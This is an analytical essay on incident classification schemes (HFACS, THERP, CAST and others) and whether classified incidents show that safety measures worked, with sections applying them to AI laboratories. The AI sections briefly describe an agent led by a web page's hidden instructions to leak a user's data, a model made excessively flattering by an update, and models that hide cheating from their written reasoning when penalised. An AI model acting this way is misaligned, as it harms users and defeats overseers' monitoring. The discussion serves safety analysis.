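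The pooled figures depend on the assumption that the categories are related. DuMouchel advises analysts to pool side effects only if they suspect a common mechanism. His simulations support the method, but he generated the simulated data from the same model he used to analyse them. His calculations also treat different side effects in one patient as independent once the model has accounted for treatment and patient group, and he warns that they may understate the uncertainty if this is wrong. Incidents counted under several attributes would raise the same problem. A published comment, *An Answer to Multiple Problems with Analysis of Data on Harms?* (2012), describes the method as a real advance that needs further testing, and raises the question of whether it might also avoid the problems of composite outcomes.

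Pooling categories that the check can affect with categories that it cannot would dilute the measured effect again. Suppose the target category falls from 20 incidents to 10 while four unrelated categories stay at 20 each. With the same assumed spread, the pooled ratio for the target is 0.72 instead of 0.5, and each unrelated category appears to have improved by about 6%. An analyst can avoid most of this by specifying in the model which categories the check could affect, so that each estimate moves towards the average for its own group. But if there is only one target category, its group contains no other categories to improve the estimate, and the laboratory again needs the 49 incidents.

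## How do safety-critical fields classify human and organisational failures?

Naming a target category in advance is easier when a usable set of categories already exists. Aviation, medicine, the chemical industry and nuclear power have been classifying failures for decades. Their schemes differ a lot, mainly because some are used to explain why a crew made a mistake, some to grade how much harm a patient suffered, and others to estimate how likely an operator is to miss a step.

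### Active failures and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason set out the distinction behind many of these schemes in his book *Human Error* (1990). An active failure is an error or violation that somebody commits directly before an incident. A latent condition is an existing weakness in supervision, design or organisation that made the incident possible. An engineer who leaves a port open in a test environment commits an active failure. If the laboratory has no second check and gives each engineer too many tests to set up, those are latent conditions, and they may have existed for months without doing any damage.

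Reason's theory became known as the Swiss cheese model. In this model, each layer of an organisation is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Latent conditions are harder to learn about from incident records than active failures, because they are also present when nothing goes wrong. If coders find time pressure in 8 of 10 incidents, but 80% of all test runs took place under the same pressure, the finding is no evidence that time pressure causes incidents. To judge whether it does, the laboratory would need to know how common time pressure was in the runs that went well, and incident records do not cover those runs.

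Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, praised Reason's model but complained that it never defined the holes, so investigators who agreed with the theory could still be unsure what to record. They designed their own scheme, HFACS, to fill that gap. They developed its first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian organisations.

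### The four levels of HFACS

HFACS has one level for active failures and three for latent ones. The 2000 version had 17 categories. SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024) describes a later version with 19, which adds categories for the physical and technological environments.

| Level | Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique in a practised routine, such as a forgotten checklist item |
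| | Decision error | An action that went as planned, although the plan was wrong for the situation |
| | Perceptual error | A wrong response to poor or misleading sensory information, such as a misjudged altitude |
| | Routine violation | A habitual breach of the rules that those in charge tolerate |
| | Exceptional violation | An isolated breach, untypical of the person and not condoned by management |
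| Preconditions | Physical environment | Weather, terrain, heat, vibration, lighting |
| | Technological environment | The design of controls, displays, checklists and automation |
| | Adverse mental state | Mental fatigue, distraction, overconfidence |
| | Adverse physiological state | Illness, lack of oxygen, spatial disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitation | A task that demands more than the person's eyesight, strength, aptitude or reaction time allows |
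| | Crew resource mismanagement | Poor communication or coordination, within the crew or with people outside it |
| | Personal readiness | Arriving unfit for duty, for example after too little rest |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Missing guidance, training or oversight |
| | Planned inappropriate operation | A schedule or crew pairing that creates unacceptable risk in normal operations |
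| | Failure to correct a known problem | A supervisor knows of a deficiency and lets it continue |
| | Supervisory violation | A supervisor wilfully disregards the rules |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Decisions about staff, money and equipment |
| | Organisational climate | Structure, policies and culture |
| | Operational process | Procedures, pace of work, incentives and formal oversight |

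Errors and violations differ in whether the person knowingly broke a rule, so a coder has to judge intent. The distinction between skill-based and decision errors resembles an older one between slips and mistakes. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) explain in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* that a worker who knows what to do but does something else has made a slip, while one who deliberately chooses the wrong procedure has made a mistake.

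Some of the boundaries between categories are subtle. A pilot who becomes disoriented in cloud is in an adverse physiological state, and makes a perceptual error only by responding to it wrongly. Breaking the rules on rest before a flight counts as a failure of personal readiness, not a violation, because it does not usually happen in the cockpit. Shappell and Wiegmann mention fixation on one task both as a source of skill-based errors and as an adverse mental state. An analyst can record both, because they are at different levels, but a single lapse then adds to two counts.

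The categories also depend on one another by design. Under Shappell and Wiegmann's definition, a coder who identifies a routine violation must then look for the people in authority who were not enforcing the rule. A campaign against routine violations could therefore also reduce the number of recorded supervisory failures, simply because coders would have fewer reasons to look for them.

According to SKYbrary, the theory holds that at least one failure occurs at each level before an accident, and that correcting any one of them would have prevented it. This strong claim could influence the data, because a coder who believes it will keep looking until they find a failure to enter under "organisational influences".

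### Coding one accident

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, stalled, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. Seventy-eight people died, four of them on the bridge. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published a detailed report. Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash briefly but do not code it in full, so the coding below is an illustration.

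The coder first lists what went wrong, starting with the crew and working backwards, then assigns each finding to a level and finally to a category.

| Finding | Level | Likely category | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain answered "off" when the first officer read out the engine anti-ice item | Unsafe act | Skill-based error, if he answered from habit | Decision error, if he thought the heating unnecessary |
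| The crew took off although they had noticed snow on the wings | Unsafe act | Decision error | Violation, because the rules forbade it |
| The captain continued the take-off when the first officer questioned the instruments | Unsafe act | Decision error | Perceptual error, because a gauge was misleading |
| Snow fell on the aircraft for 49 minutes between de-icing and take-off | Precondition | Physical environment | None |
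| Ice blocked the engine sensors, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines produced | Precondition | Technological environment | None |
| The first officer voiced doubts and the captain dismissed them | Precondition | Crew resource mismanagement | None |
| Two pilots with little experience of flying jets in winter were flying together | Supervision | Planned inappropriate operation | Inadequate supervision, if the fault was missing training |
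| The airline was growing fast and promoted captains sooner than was usual | Organisation | Resource management | Operational process |

Five of the eight findings could plausibly be given a different code. If two coders chose different codes for all five, they would still agree on the level of all eight findings, but on the category of only three.

The first row shows why this matters for judging a safety measure. Suppose the airline had introduced training to stop pilots answering checklist items from habit. This crash would belong to the target category only if the captain answered from habit, and he died in the crash, so no one could ask him. The supervision code is also uncertain. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the crew pairing may have been equally responsible, but acknowledge that the investigators' report did not specifically address it. A coder who used only the report's findings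 might leave the supervision level blank.

The results also depend on which version of the scheme is used. The 19-category version has categories for the weather and the iced sensors, but the 2000 version does not. An analyst comparing accidents coded under the two versions would see environmental causes appear only because the categories had changed.

### How often coders agree

Shappell and Wiegmann wrote in 2000 that tests had repeatedly shown HFACS to be reliable and that it had been useful in about 1,000 military accidents. In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001), Wiegmann and Shappell applied it to American commercial accidents from 1990 to 1996 and reported that it "reliably accommodated all human causal factors". This is mainly a claim that every factor fitted into some category, and it doesn't establish whether two people would have picked the same one.

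Independent tests of HFACS have been less favourable. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) asked air traffic controllers and human factors specialists to code military air traffic control incidents. Both groups showed low consensus at the category level.

The most detailed figures come from a paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2011) that has the same title and abstract as Olsen's and received a retraction notice in January 2021. Its results fit Olsen's summary and may be Olsen's own, but they are best treated as unconfirmed. According to the paper, four Australian military controllers and three European specialists spent an average of four hours on a 21-page training book, then assigned one category to each finding in 14 incident reports. The paper also cites an earlier test by Olsen and Shorrock of the Australian military's adapted version, which adds finer "descriptors"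 below the categories.

| Scheme and level of detail | Agreement |
|---|---|
| HFACS, four levels | 62% |
| HFACS, 19 categories | 35.6% |
| Australian military version, categories | 39.9% |
| Australian military version, descriptors | 19.8% |

Agreement was below the 70% target even when measured at the four levels. At the category level, the specialists agreed no more often than the controllers (34.5% against 36.1%), although they had worked in human factors for 21 years on average. Neither group ever agreed on a routine violation or on a problem of organisational climate.

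Agreement inevitably falls somewhat when coders have more categories to choose from. If they picked at random and used all options equally often, they would agree 25% of the time on four levels and about 5% on 19 categories. Correcting for chance agreement as kappa does gives 0.49 for the levels and 0.32 for the categories, so chance explains part of the gap, but much of it remains. Both corrected figures are probably a little too high, because real coders prefer some categories to others, which makes chance agreement more common.

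### What counts as agreement

Other studies report much higher figures. According to Wang and colleagues, agreement was 60% to 85% in many tests of HFACS, and kappa was 0.93 to 0.95 in a test of an early version. In Li and Harris's study of 523 Taiwanese air force accidents, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist agreed 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the category.

Some of the difference comes from how agreement was calculated. Li and Harris's coders judged whether each category was present in each accident, so agreeing that a category was absent also counted. When a category is rare, most of the score comes from these easy cases, as it did when two coders looked for open connections in 40 incidents.

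The air traffic control study used an index that divides the number of agreements by the number of agreements plus disagreements, leaving out joint absences. Wang and colleagues also object to kappa. They argue that trained coders make informed choices, so agreement expected from random guessing should not be subtracted, and that kappa changes with how common a category is, which makes studies hard to compare. The second objection is fair, but the first is weaker. Two people who both choose "decision error" whenever they are unsure are not guessing at random, but they would agree fairly often without having learned anything from the report.

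The treatment of absences may also explain a result that seems to contradict the table. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense ...*, O'Connor had 123 naval aviators code two accident scenarios using the department's version of HFACS, which has 147 very fine codes. The aviators agreed reasonably well on most codes. Wang and colleagues give his average as 0.67 for the fine codes and only 0.38 for the broader categories, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same answer. Most of the 147 codes probably had nothing to do with either scenario, and it is easy to agree that a code does not apply.

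### The argument over training

HFACS's developers defended its reliability in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015), which reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training, samples were larger and researchers had changed the original scheme less.

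Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center disagreed in a 2017 letter. By his count, 8 of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, which left him with too little evidence to support it. He also said that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. The authors replied that low agreement came from untrained coders, altered versions of the scheme, small numbers of cases, and two-step tests in which coders had to find the causal factors in a report before classifying them.

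The last of these is a good point, because if one coder lists a factor that the other never noticed, they disagree before either chooses a category. But it does not explain the air traffic control results, at least as Wang and colleagues report them, because those coders were given the findings. They also used the original scheme. A small number of cases makes a result less certain, but there is no particular reason for it to lower agreement. That leaves training, which was only four hours with a workbook.

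Better training seems to help. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), Ergai, Cohen and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals recruited from two-day HFACS workshops to classify 95 causal factors, five for each category, and concluded that the scheme was reliable. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts classify problems that observers had noted during heart operations. Kappa was 0.635 and 0.642 in the two studies, and 0.660 and 0.726 when the analysts coded only preconditions.

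HFACS's developers co-wrote both studies, and the coders had an easier task than investigators do. Causal factors written out one by one are much clearer than an incident report, and real incidents do not fall evenly into 19 categories. The results suggest what trained people can achieve with well-prepared material, and tired engineers filling in a form at an AI laboratory would probably do worse.

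Besides training, redesigning a classification system can improve its reliability. In a doctoral thesis, Olsen (2016) developed recommendations for designing such systems and tried them on the Australian military version of HFACS. According to the university's summary, Olsen improved reliability by more than 20 per cent at every level of detail. Some of the disagreement must therefore have come from the categories.

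Coders can also classify only what people report. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots and found that the number of reports depended on the type of active failure. Confidential reports contained more information about latent failures. An airline that switched to confidential reporting could therefore see more organisational causes in its records even if the organisation had not changed. At a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting.

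### Schemes that answer other questions

HFACS covers why people acted as they did. Medicine, the process industries and nuclear power also use schemes that describe what happened, rate how bad it was or estimate how likely an error is. Four well-known ones are the World Health Organization's framework for classifying patient safety incidents, the American NCC MERP index of medication errors, the American Petroleum Institute's standard API RP 754, and the nuclear method THERP.

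| Scheme | What people record | How finely | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | Type of incident, contributing factors, harm, detection and response | 10 classes, with 13 incident types in one of them | What happened to the patient, and in what circumstances? |
| NCC MERP index | How far a medication error got and how much harm it did | 9 categories, A to I | How serious was the error? |
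| API RP 754 | Releases of hazardous material, and warning signs | 4 tiers | How often does a plant lose control of dangerous substances? |
| THERP | The steps of a task and how each can fail | A probability for each step | How likely is an error in this task? |

The WHO's 2009 framework records an incident's type, contributing factors and degree of harm separately. If a nurse gives the wrong drug because two vials look alike, the incident type is medication, the packaging is a contributing factor, and the degree of harm ranges from none to death. A hospital that introduced distinctive packaging could therefore count every incident in which packaging contributed, whatever the drug or degree of harm. The WHO described the framework as conceptual and not yet a complete classification, so a hospital still has to decide on many of the detailed categories.

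The NCC MERP index classifies medication errors by whether they reached the patient and how much harm they did, and it leaves out causes. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error. In category B an error occurred but did not reach the patient, in C and D it reached the patient without causing harm, and in E to I it caused harm, up to death. A tenfold overdose could be in B or in I, depending on whether somebody noticed it in time. The index therefore cannot identify incidents that a new prescription form should have prevented, but it is useful for evaluating measures that catch errors. Suppose 100 prescribing errors occur in a month and 60 reach patients. A pharmacist then starts checking every prescription, and a month later there are again 100 errors but only 30 reach patients. The total number of errors has not changed, but the number in category B has risen from 40 to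 70. An AI laboratory would need a similar scale to evaluate a monitor that stops agents in mid-action.

API RP 754 is a standard written in response to the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP, the refinery's owner, had taken declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its processes were safe. But injuries from slips and falls had little to do with the risk of an explosion. The standard instead counts releases of material from the equipment that should contain it. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases, such as those that cause a death or let a large quantity escape within an hour, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how those systems are managed, for example whether inspections are overdue.

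Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. This gives them a common but rough measure of exposure. If a refinery automated some jobs, its rate would rise because its employees worked fewer hours, even if it released no more material than before.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, estimates how likely errors are before a task is carried out. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst divides a planned task into steps and lists how each could go wrong. The operator might omit a step or do it incorrectly, for instance by choosing the wrong switch or acting too late. The analyst then looks up a basic probability for each error and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. In the handbook, the probability of skipping an item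 in a long written procedure is about 1 in 100 without tick boxes and 3 in 1,000 if operators use tick boxes correctly.

The handbook also deals with a problem that applies to any second check, which is that the checker may make the same mistake as the operator. Let N be the probability that the checker would miss an error when working independently. If the operator has already made the error, the probability that the checker misses it becomes:

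| Dependence between the two | Formula | If N = 0.1 | Both fail, if the operator errs 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

If a second engineer glances at the first one's screen and agrees that a sandbox looks sealed, the check might belong in the "high" row. It would then prevent fewer than half of the errors instead of nine-tenths.

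Many of THERP's numbers rest on expert judgement, which newer projects try to replace with data. Gursel and colleagues mention one such project, HuREX, which estimates error probabilities using data from nuclear plant simulators and real events. Simulators make this easier because researchers can also see when operators made no errors, so they can count the opportunities for error as well as the errors themselves.

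### What gets lost in the boxes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more fundamentally to schemes like HFACS. She argues that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts, including parts that work as intended, and that a list of separate failures leaves those interactions out. In 2004 she proposed an alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a control problem and accidents as the result of inadequate control. In STAMP, people, organisations and machines each control something, act on a model of it, and rely on feedback to keep that model accurate.

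CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating accidents with this model. The investigator first identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure, which shows who controlled what and what feedback they received. For each controller, the investigator works out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why this seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication between organisations, and recommends changes.

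In the Air Florida crash, a CAST diagram would include the tower and the ground crew who de-iced the aircraft, as well as the pilots and their airline. The ground crew worked for a different airline, so they do not fit easily into HFACS's single chain from pilot to supervisor to management. The diagram would also connect facts that the coding table lists separately. Because the anti-ice system was off, ice blocked the sensors. The gauges then showed about the thrust the captain expected, although the engines were producing less, and this gave him a reason to dismiss the first officer's doubts. Ice on the wings also made the aircraft less able to cope with the missing thrust. HFACS records a technological precondition and a decision error, but not that one helped to cause the other.

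Adding up the counts for different causes can overstate how many accidents would be prevented by fixing them. Suppose ten crashes each required both a blocked sensor and a captain who ignored a warning. HFACS would record ten of each. Better sensors alone would prevent all ten crashes, and so would better communication, so doing both would prevent ten crashes rather than the 20 suggested by adding the counts.

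*Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes related criticisms: factors can overlap between the levels of HFACS, the system represents changing risks poorly, and it doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The paper also describes attempts to fix these problems by combining HFACS with other methods. A Bayesian network, for example, estimates how the probability of one factor depends on others, so it can recover some of the connections between factors while keeping the categories.

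Testing for links between categories needs a lot of data, though. Nineteen yes-or-no categories form 171 pairs, and if none were really linked, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce eight or nine false links on average. Lv and colleagues cite a study by Yang that searched 205 rail accident reports for links between levels. Few AI laboratories are likely to have that many well-investigated incidents.

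Leveson's objection is convincing as advice on how to investigate an accident and choose a remedy, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the remedy worked. Two CAST reports, one from before a change and one from after it, may contain different diagrams and explanations, and there is no obvious way to compare them numerically. Calculating a rate ratio requires something to count. Some parts of STAMP can be counted, such as its four types of unsafe control action: nobody takes the action when it is needed, somebody takes it when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. But reducing an accident to one of these types again leaves out most of the interactions.

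A laboratory could use both approaches. It could first analyse its most serious incidents with something like CAST to learn which conditions combined to cause them. It could then define a category for that combination from facts that coders can check in every incident, such as "the environment was connected and the model had been told that it was not", and count the incidents that fit.

### Applying these schemes to AI

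Borrowing from older industries is a popular idea. At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting approaches such as nuclear safety frameworks to AI. Some published work instead uses AI to apply the older industries' schemes. Lv and colleagues describe researchers combining language models with HFACS to extract causes from accident reports.

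HFACS is awkward for AI incidents because it was built around human operators. In 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the operator had been distracted, and it also found wider deficiencies in risk assessment and oversight. Those findings fit HFACS well enough. But the software, which was driving the car, would probably have to go under "technological environment", as a precondition for the operator's error.

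Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, put the AI agent in the operator's place. Drawing on HFACS and on Leveson's work, they divide the causes of incidents into three groups:

- system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools;
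- contextual factors, which depend on the situation: the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives;
- cognitive errors, which are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

Cognitive errors correspond roughly to unsafe acts, while contextual and system factors resemble preconditions and latent conditions. In one example, a web page contains hidden instructions that make an agent send a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor. Blocking known malicious sites could address the first, and better input filtering could address the second.

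The framework has no separate level for supervision or organisation. In the Anthropic incidents, the open internet connection and the false statement that there was no connection would both be contextual factors, and the model's belief that its targets were simulated would be a cognitive error. But the time pressure at the company that ran the tests and Anthropic's reliance on a single layer of defence have no obvious place. To find out whether more staff or an extra review step had helped, a laboratory would need to add something like HFACS's upper two levels.

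Ezell and colleagues admit that their categories can overlap. For example, the reward function used in training is part of the system, but it also defines the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. This is sensible for preventing the next incident, but it could distort comparisons over time. If a laboratory began to favour writing clearer instructions over redesigning rewards, its coders might start to classify the same kinds of failure as contextual, and system failures would appear to become rarer.

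They also give an example of the interactions that concern Leveson. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to the flattery when combined. A coder could enter "training and feedback data" and "learning methods" for this incident, but neither entry would show that the combination was the problem.

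The evidence for cognitive errors is in one respect better than it was for Flight 90, because many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep these records for investigators, but they also cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. If a laboratory introduces such a penalty as a safety measure, the model may cheat just as often while its written reasoning looks innocent. Coders who rely on that reasoning will then record fewer deliberate violations and more honest mistakes.

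## Have classified incidents shown that safety measures worked in other fields?

Hospitals and airlines have both used classified incidents to judge whether safety measures worked. The most convincing results come from hospitals and concern one narrow category of infection.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends at or near the heart, and bacteria that enter the blood through it can kill the patient. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham et al., 2006) evaluated Keystone ICU, a programme to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion at the groin, and removing unneeded catheters. Staff worked through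 a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped colleagues who skipped a step.

The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days. Each day a patient had a central catheter counted as one catheter-day, however many catheters the patient had. Infection-control staff independent of the intensive care teams did the counting, using a national definition that excluded bloodstream infections originating elsewhere in the body. The outcome therefore closely matched the target category, and the researchers knew the exposure from the number of catheter-days.

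The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between hospitals gave a rate ratio of 0.62 for the first three months after implementation and 0.34 for the last three (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50).

The raw averages imply a ratio of 0.18, which makes the intervention look much more effective than the model's 0.34 does. This is probably partly because a simple average gives small units as much weight as large ones. A unit with two infections in 50 catheter-days has a rate of 40 per 1,000, which drops to zero if it happens to have no infections the next quarter.

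The paper's best-known result, that the median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The median unit had recorded only two infections in the baseline period. If its expected count were still two, it would record none about 14% of the time by chance. If its rate had fallen to 0.62 times the baseline, that chance would be about 29%. The pooled ratios are better evidence because they cover 375,757 catheter-days.

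The study had no control group, and the researchers could not randomise because all the teams wanted the programme and wanted to choose their own starting date. They gave three reasons for thinking the programme had reduced infections: units started at different times, infections kept falling as the programme continued, and there had been no similar fall outside Michigan. But infections would also have kept falling if they had already been in decline, and the baseline was too short to rule this out. Forty units began immediately and had no baseline data, and another 35 began within the next three months.

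Leaving out the units with missing baseline data did not weaken the result. In the 53 units with continuous records, the ratio fell to 0.15. Exposure also changed little. Units that started in the summer of 2004 had 4,779 catheter-days a month beforehand and between 4,757 and 5,469 afterwards.

Nobody observed whether staff followed the five practices, but there is some evidence that practice changed. When the programme started, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 43 hospitals stocked it in their catheter-insertion carts. The hospitals also introduced other safety measures in the same period, including a daily goals sheet and a programme to improve safety culture, so the study could not establish which component was responsible for the result.

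### The same fall in England

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan, which included more than 200 intensive care units. In adult units, the infection rate fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. This fall alone does not show that the programme worked.

But the units had joined in groups at different times, so those already taking part could be compared with those still waiting to join. If the programme had caused the fall, the waiting units should have had higher rates. Instead, each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training. The decline did not speed up after training either. Infections that patients had acquired before they entered intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel.

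The evaluators concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals had been under pressure for years to reduce infections. Chopra and Shojania (2012), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, thought a change in measurement was more likely. Doctors find these infections by ordering blood cultures, laboratory tests for bacteria in the blood. If they believe they have prevented infections, they may order fewer cultures and therefore find fewer infections.

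Testing habits differed between hospitals. In 17 units that the evaluators checked, the number of blood cultures per 100 patient-days ranged from 4.8 to 39.6. Outside reviewers largely agreed with the units about which positive cultures counted as catheter infections (kappa was 0.71), but neither could classify an infection in a patient whom nobody had tested. Chopra and Shojania's explanation is therefore possible, but these figures don't establish it, because the units' testing habits may not have changed during the programme.

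The result also does not show that the five practices are useless, because most of the units being compared already used them. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, based on observation in English intensive care units, found that staff already knew the recommended practices and used them widely, even in two units outside the programme. In 11 of the 17 participating units, the main or only response to the programme was to set up a system for collecting data. According to Chopra and Shojania, chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes produce reductions comparable to those reported for the whole package.

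The practices' effectiveness could explain both programmes' results if Michigan adopted them during its study and England had largely adopted them beforehand. A background decline in both places could also explain the results. Shojania and Thomas call the evidence mixed for this reason in *Trends in adverse events over time*, though they regard Keystone as a landmark.

A later American trial by Marsteller and colleagues (2012) is stronger evidence that such a programme can work. They randomly assigned 45 intensive care units to start either immediately or later. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the waiting group. The first group had more room to improve, and its high starting rate may have been partly due to chance. But a return to the average alone can't easily explain why it ended below the waiting group.

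### All harms in North Carolina

In *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010) examined whether American hospitals had become safer after years of effort. They reviewed 100 admissions from each quarter of 2002 to 2007 at 10 randomly selected hospitals in North Carolina. Reviewers used a trigger tool, searching each patient's record for signs of possible harm, such as an abnormal laboratory result, and investigating those they found. They read the records in random order so that any gradual change in their own standards would not look like a change in the hospitals.

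The sample contained roughly 600 harms, or about 25 per 100 admissions. Reviewers employed by the hospitals found essentially no trend. They estimated each year's harm rate at 0.99 times the previous year's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.04. Compounded over the five years from 2002 to 2007, that interval runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 22%, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

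A success like Keystone's could go undetected in such data because they cover so many kinds of harm. Suppose catheter infections made up 5% of all harms and every hospital cut them by 66%. By the dilution formula, total harms would fall by 3.3%. Detecting that fall would take about 14,000 harms before the change and nearly as many after it, but the study had 600.

But breadth does not explain everything, because Keystone tested a specific programme and the North Carolina study did not. Shojania and Thomas point out that an improvement would have required effective safety measures, hospitals that used them, and a tool able to detect the result, and they thought all three were lacking. A flat total could mean that hospitals did nothing useful or that they greatly reduced a few uncommon harms.

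The study also measured a somewhat narrower category, harms that the reviewers considered preventable. Hospital reviewers again found no significant change. External reviewers of the same hospitals found a yearly ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.00), which would be a fall of about a third over five years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is at most a hint that preventable harms were falling.

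It is also difficult to judge whether a harm was preventable, and Shojania and Thomas note that doctors often disagree about it. They argue that counting the specific harm a measure targets makes this judgement unnecessary.

The trigger tool's results also depend on how reliably reviewers apply it. Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*, tested this by having hospital reviewers and external reviewers examine the same records. However well reviewers agree, they can find only what staff wrote down. Shojania and Thomas describe a Dutch study in which the share of hospital patients with an adverse event rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008, while the rate of preventable events did not change. They suggest that attention to patient safety may have led staff to document more, which would have made the hospitals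 look more dangerous.

A broad review can still reveal new types of harm that a narrow count would miss. Shojania and Thomas argue that an unchanged total could represent progress if hospitals had eliminated the old harms and new treatments had introduced others. This is reasonable, but it requires evidence that the old harms fell, which the total cannot provide.

### Rule-breaking in naval aviation

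The developers of HFACS, the four-level scheme for coding human and organisational causes, report that the US Navy used it to code its aviation accidents and found that routine violations had contributed to nearly a third of them. They say that after the Navy introduced measures against rule-breaking, violations contributed to a smaller percentage of accidents, and that the reduction lasted.

This is good evidence that classification helped the Navy find a problem, but much weaker evidence that the measures solved it. The outcome was the percentage of accidents that involved violations, which can fall without any decrease in violations. If 10 of 30 accidents involve a violation, the figure is 33%. If there are then 10 more accidents from other causes, it drops to 25%, although 10 accidents still involve violations. Measuring the number of accidents with violations per 100,000 flight hours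 would avoid this problem.

The Navy also chose to target violations because there were so many of them, which makes some later decline likely even without a remedy. Coders had to decide whether an act was a routine violation, meaning a habitual one that superiors tolerated. In the disputed reliability study of air traffic control incidents, neither group of coders ever agreed on a routine violation. After a campaign against rule-breaking, an investigator might well classify a borderline case as an error, particularly if the pilot had died and could not explain why he ignored the rule. The test would have been stronger if coders who did not know the dates had reclassified accidents from both periods, or if the analysis had compared squadrons that introduced the measures at different times.

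### Flying into the ground

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft was working normally and was under the crew's control. Aviation investigators call this controlled flight into terrain, a category that also covers crews flying into water or an obstacle without realising the danger in time.

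The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems. The early systems mainly measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it and warned the crew if that height was shrinking too quickly, so they could give very little warning of a steep mountain ahead. When an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the alarm sounded only about 12 seconds before impact. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn of a mountain ahead.

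Controlled flight into terrain became much rarer among large airliners over the following decades. Its frequency is a better measure of how well terrain warning systems work than the total number of accidents, because these systems cannot prevent engine fires or runway collisions. These accidents are also easier to classify than violations, since investigators can usually establish from the wreckage and flight recorders whether the aircraft was controllable, without having to decide whether a warning would have saved it.

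The causal evidence is stronger than for the Navy's measures, mainly because the mechanism is direct. Investigators can reconstruct a flight path and calculate when a particular system would have sounded and whether the crew would still have had time to climb. They can also identify crashes in which the system detected the danger but the pilots didn't respond. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit a mountain in Indonesia after its crew switched off the terrain warning, apparently believing it was false.

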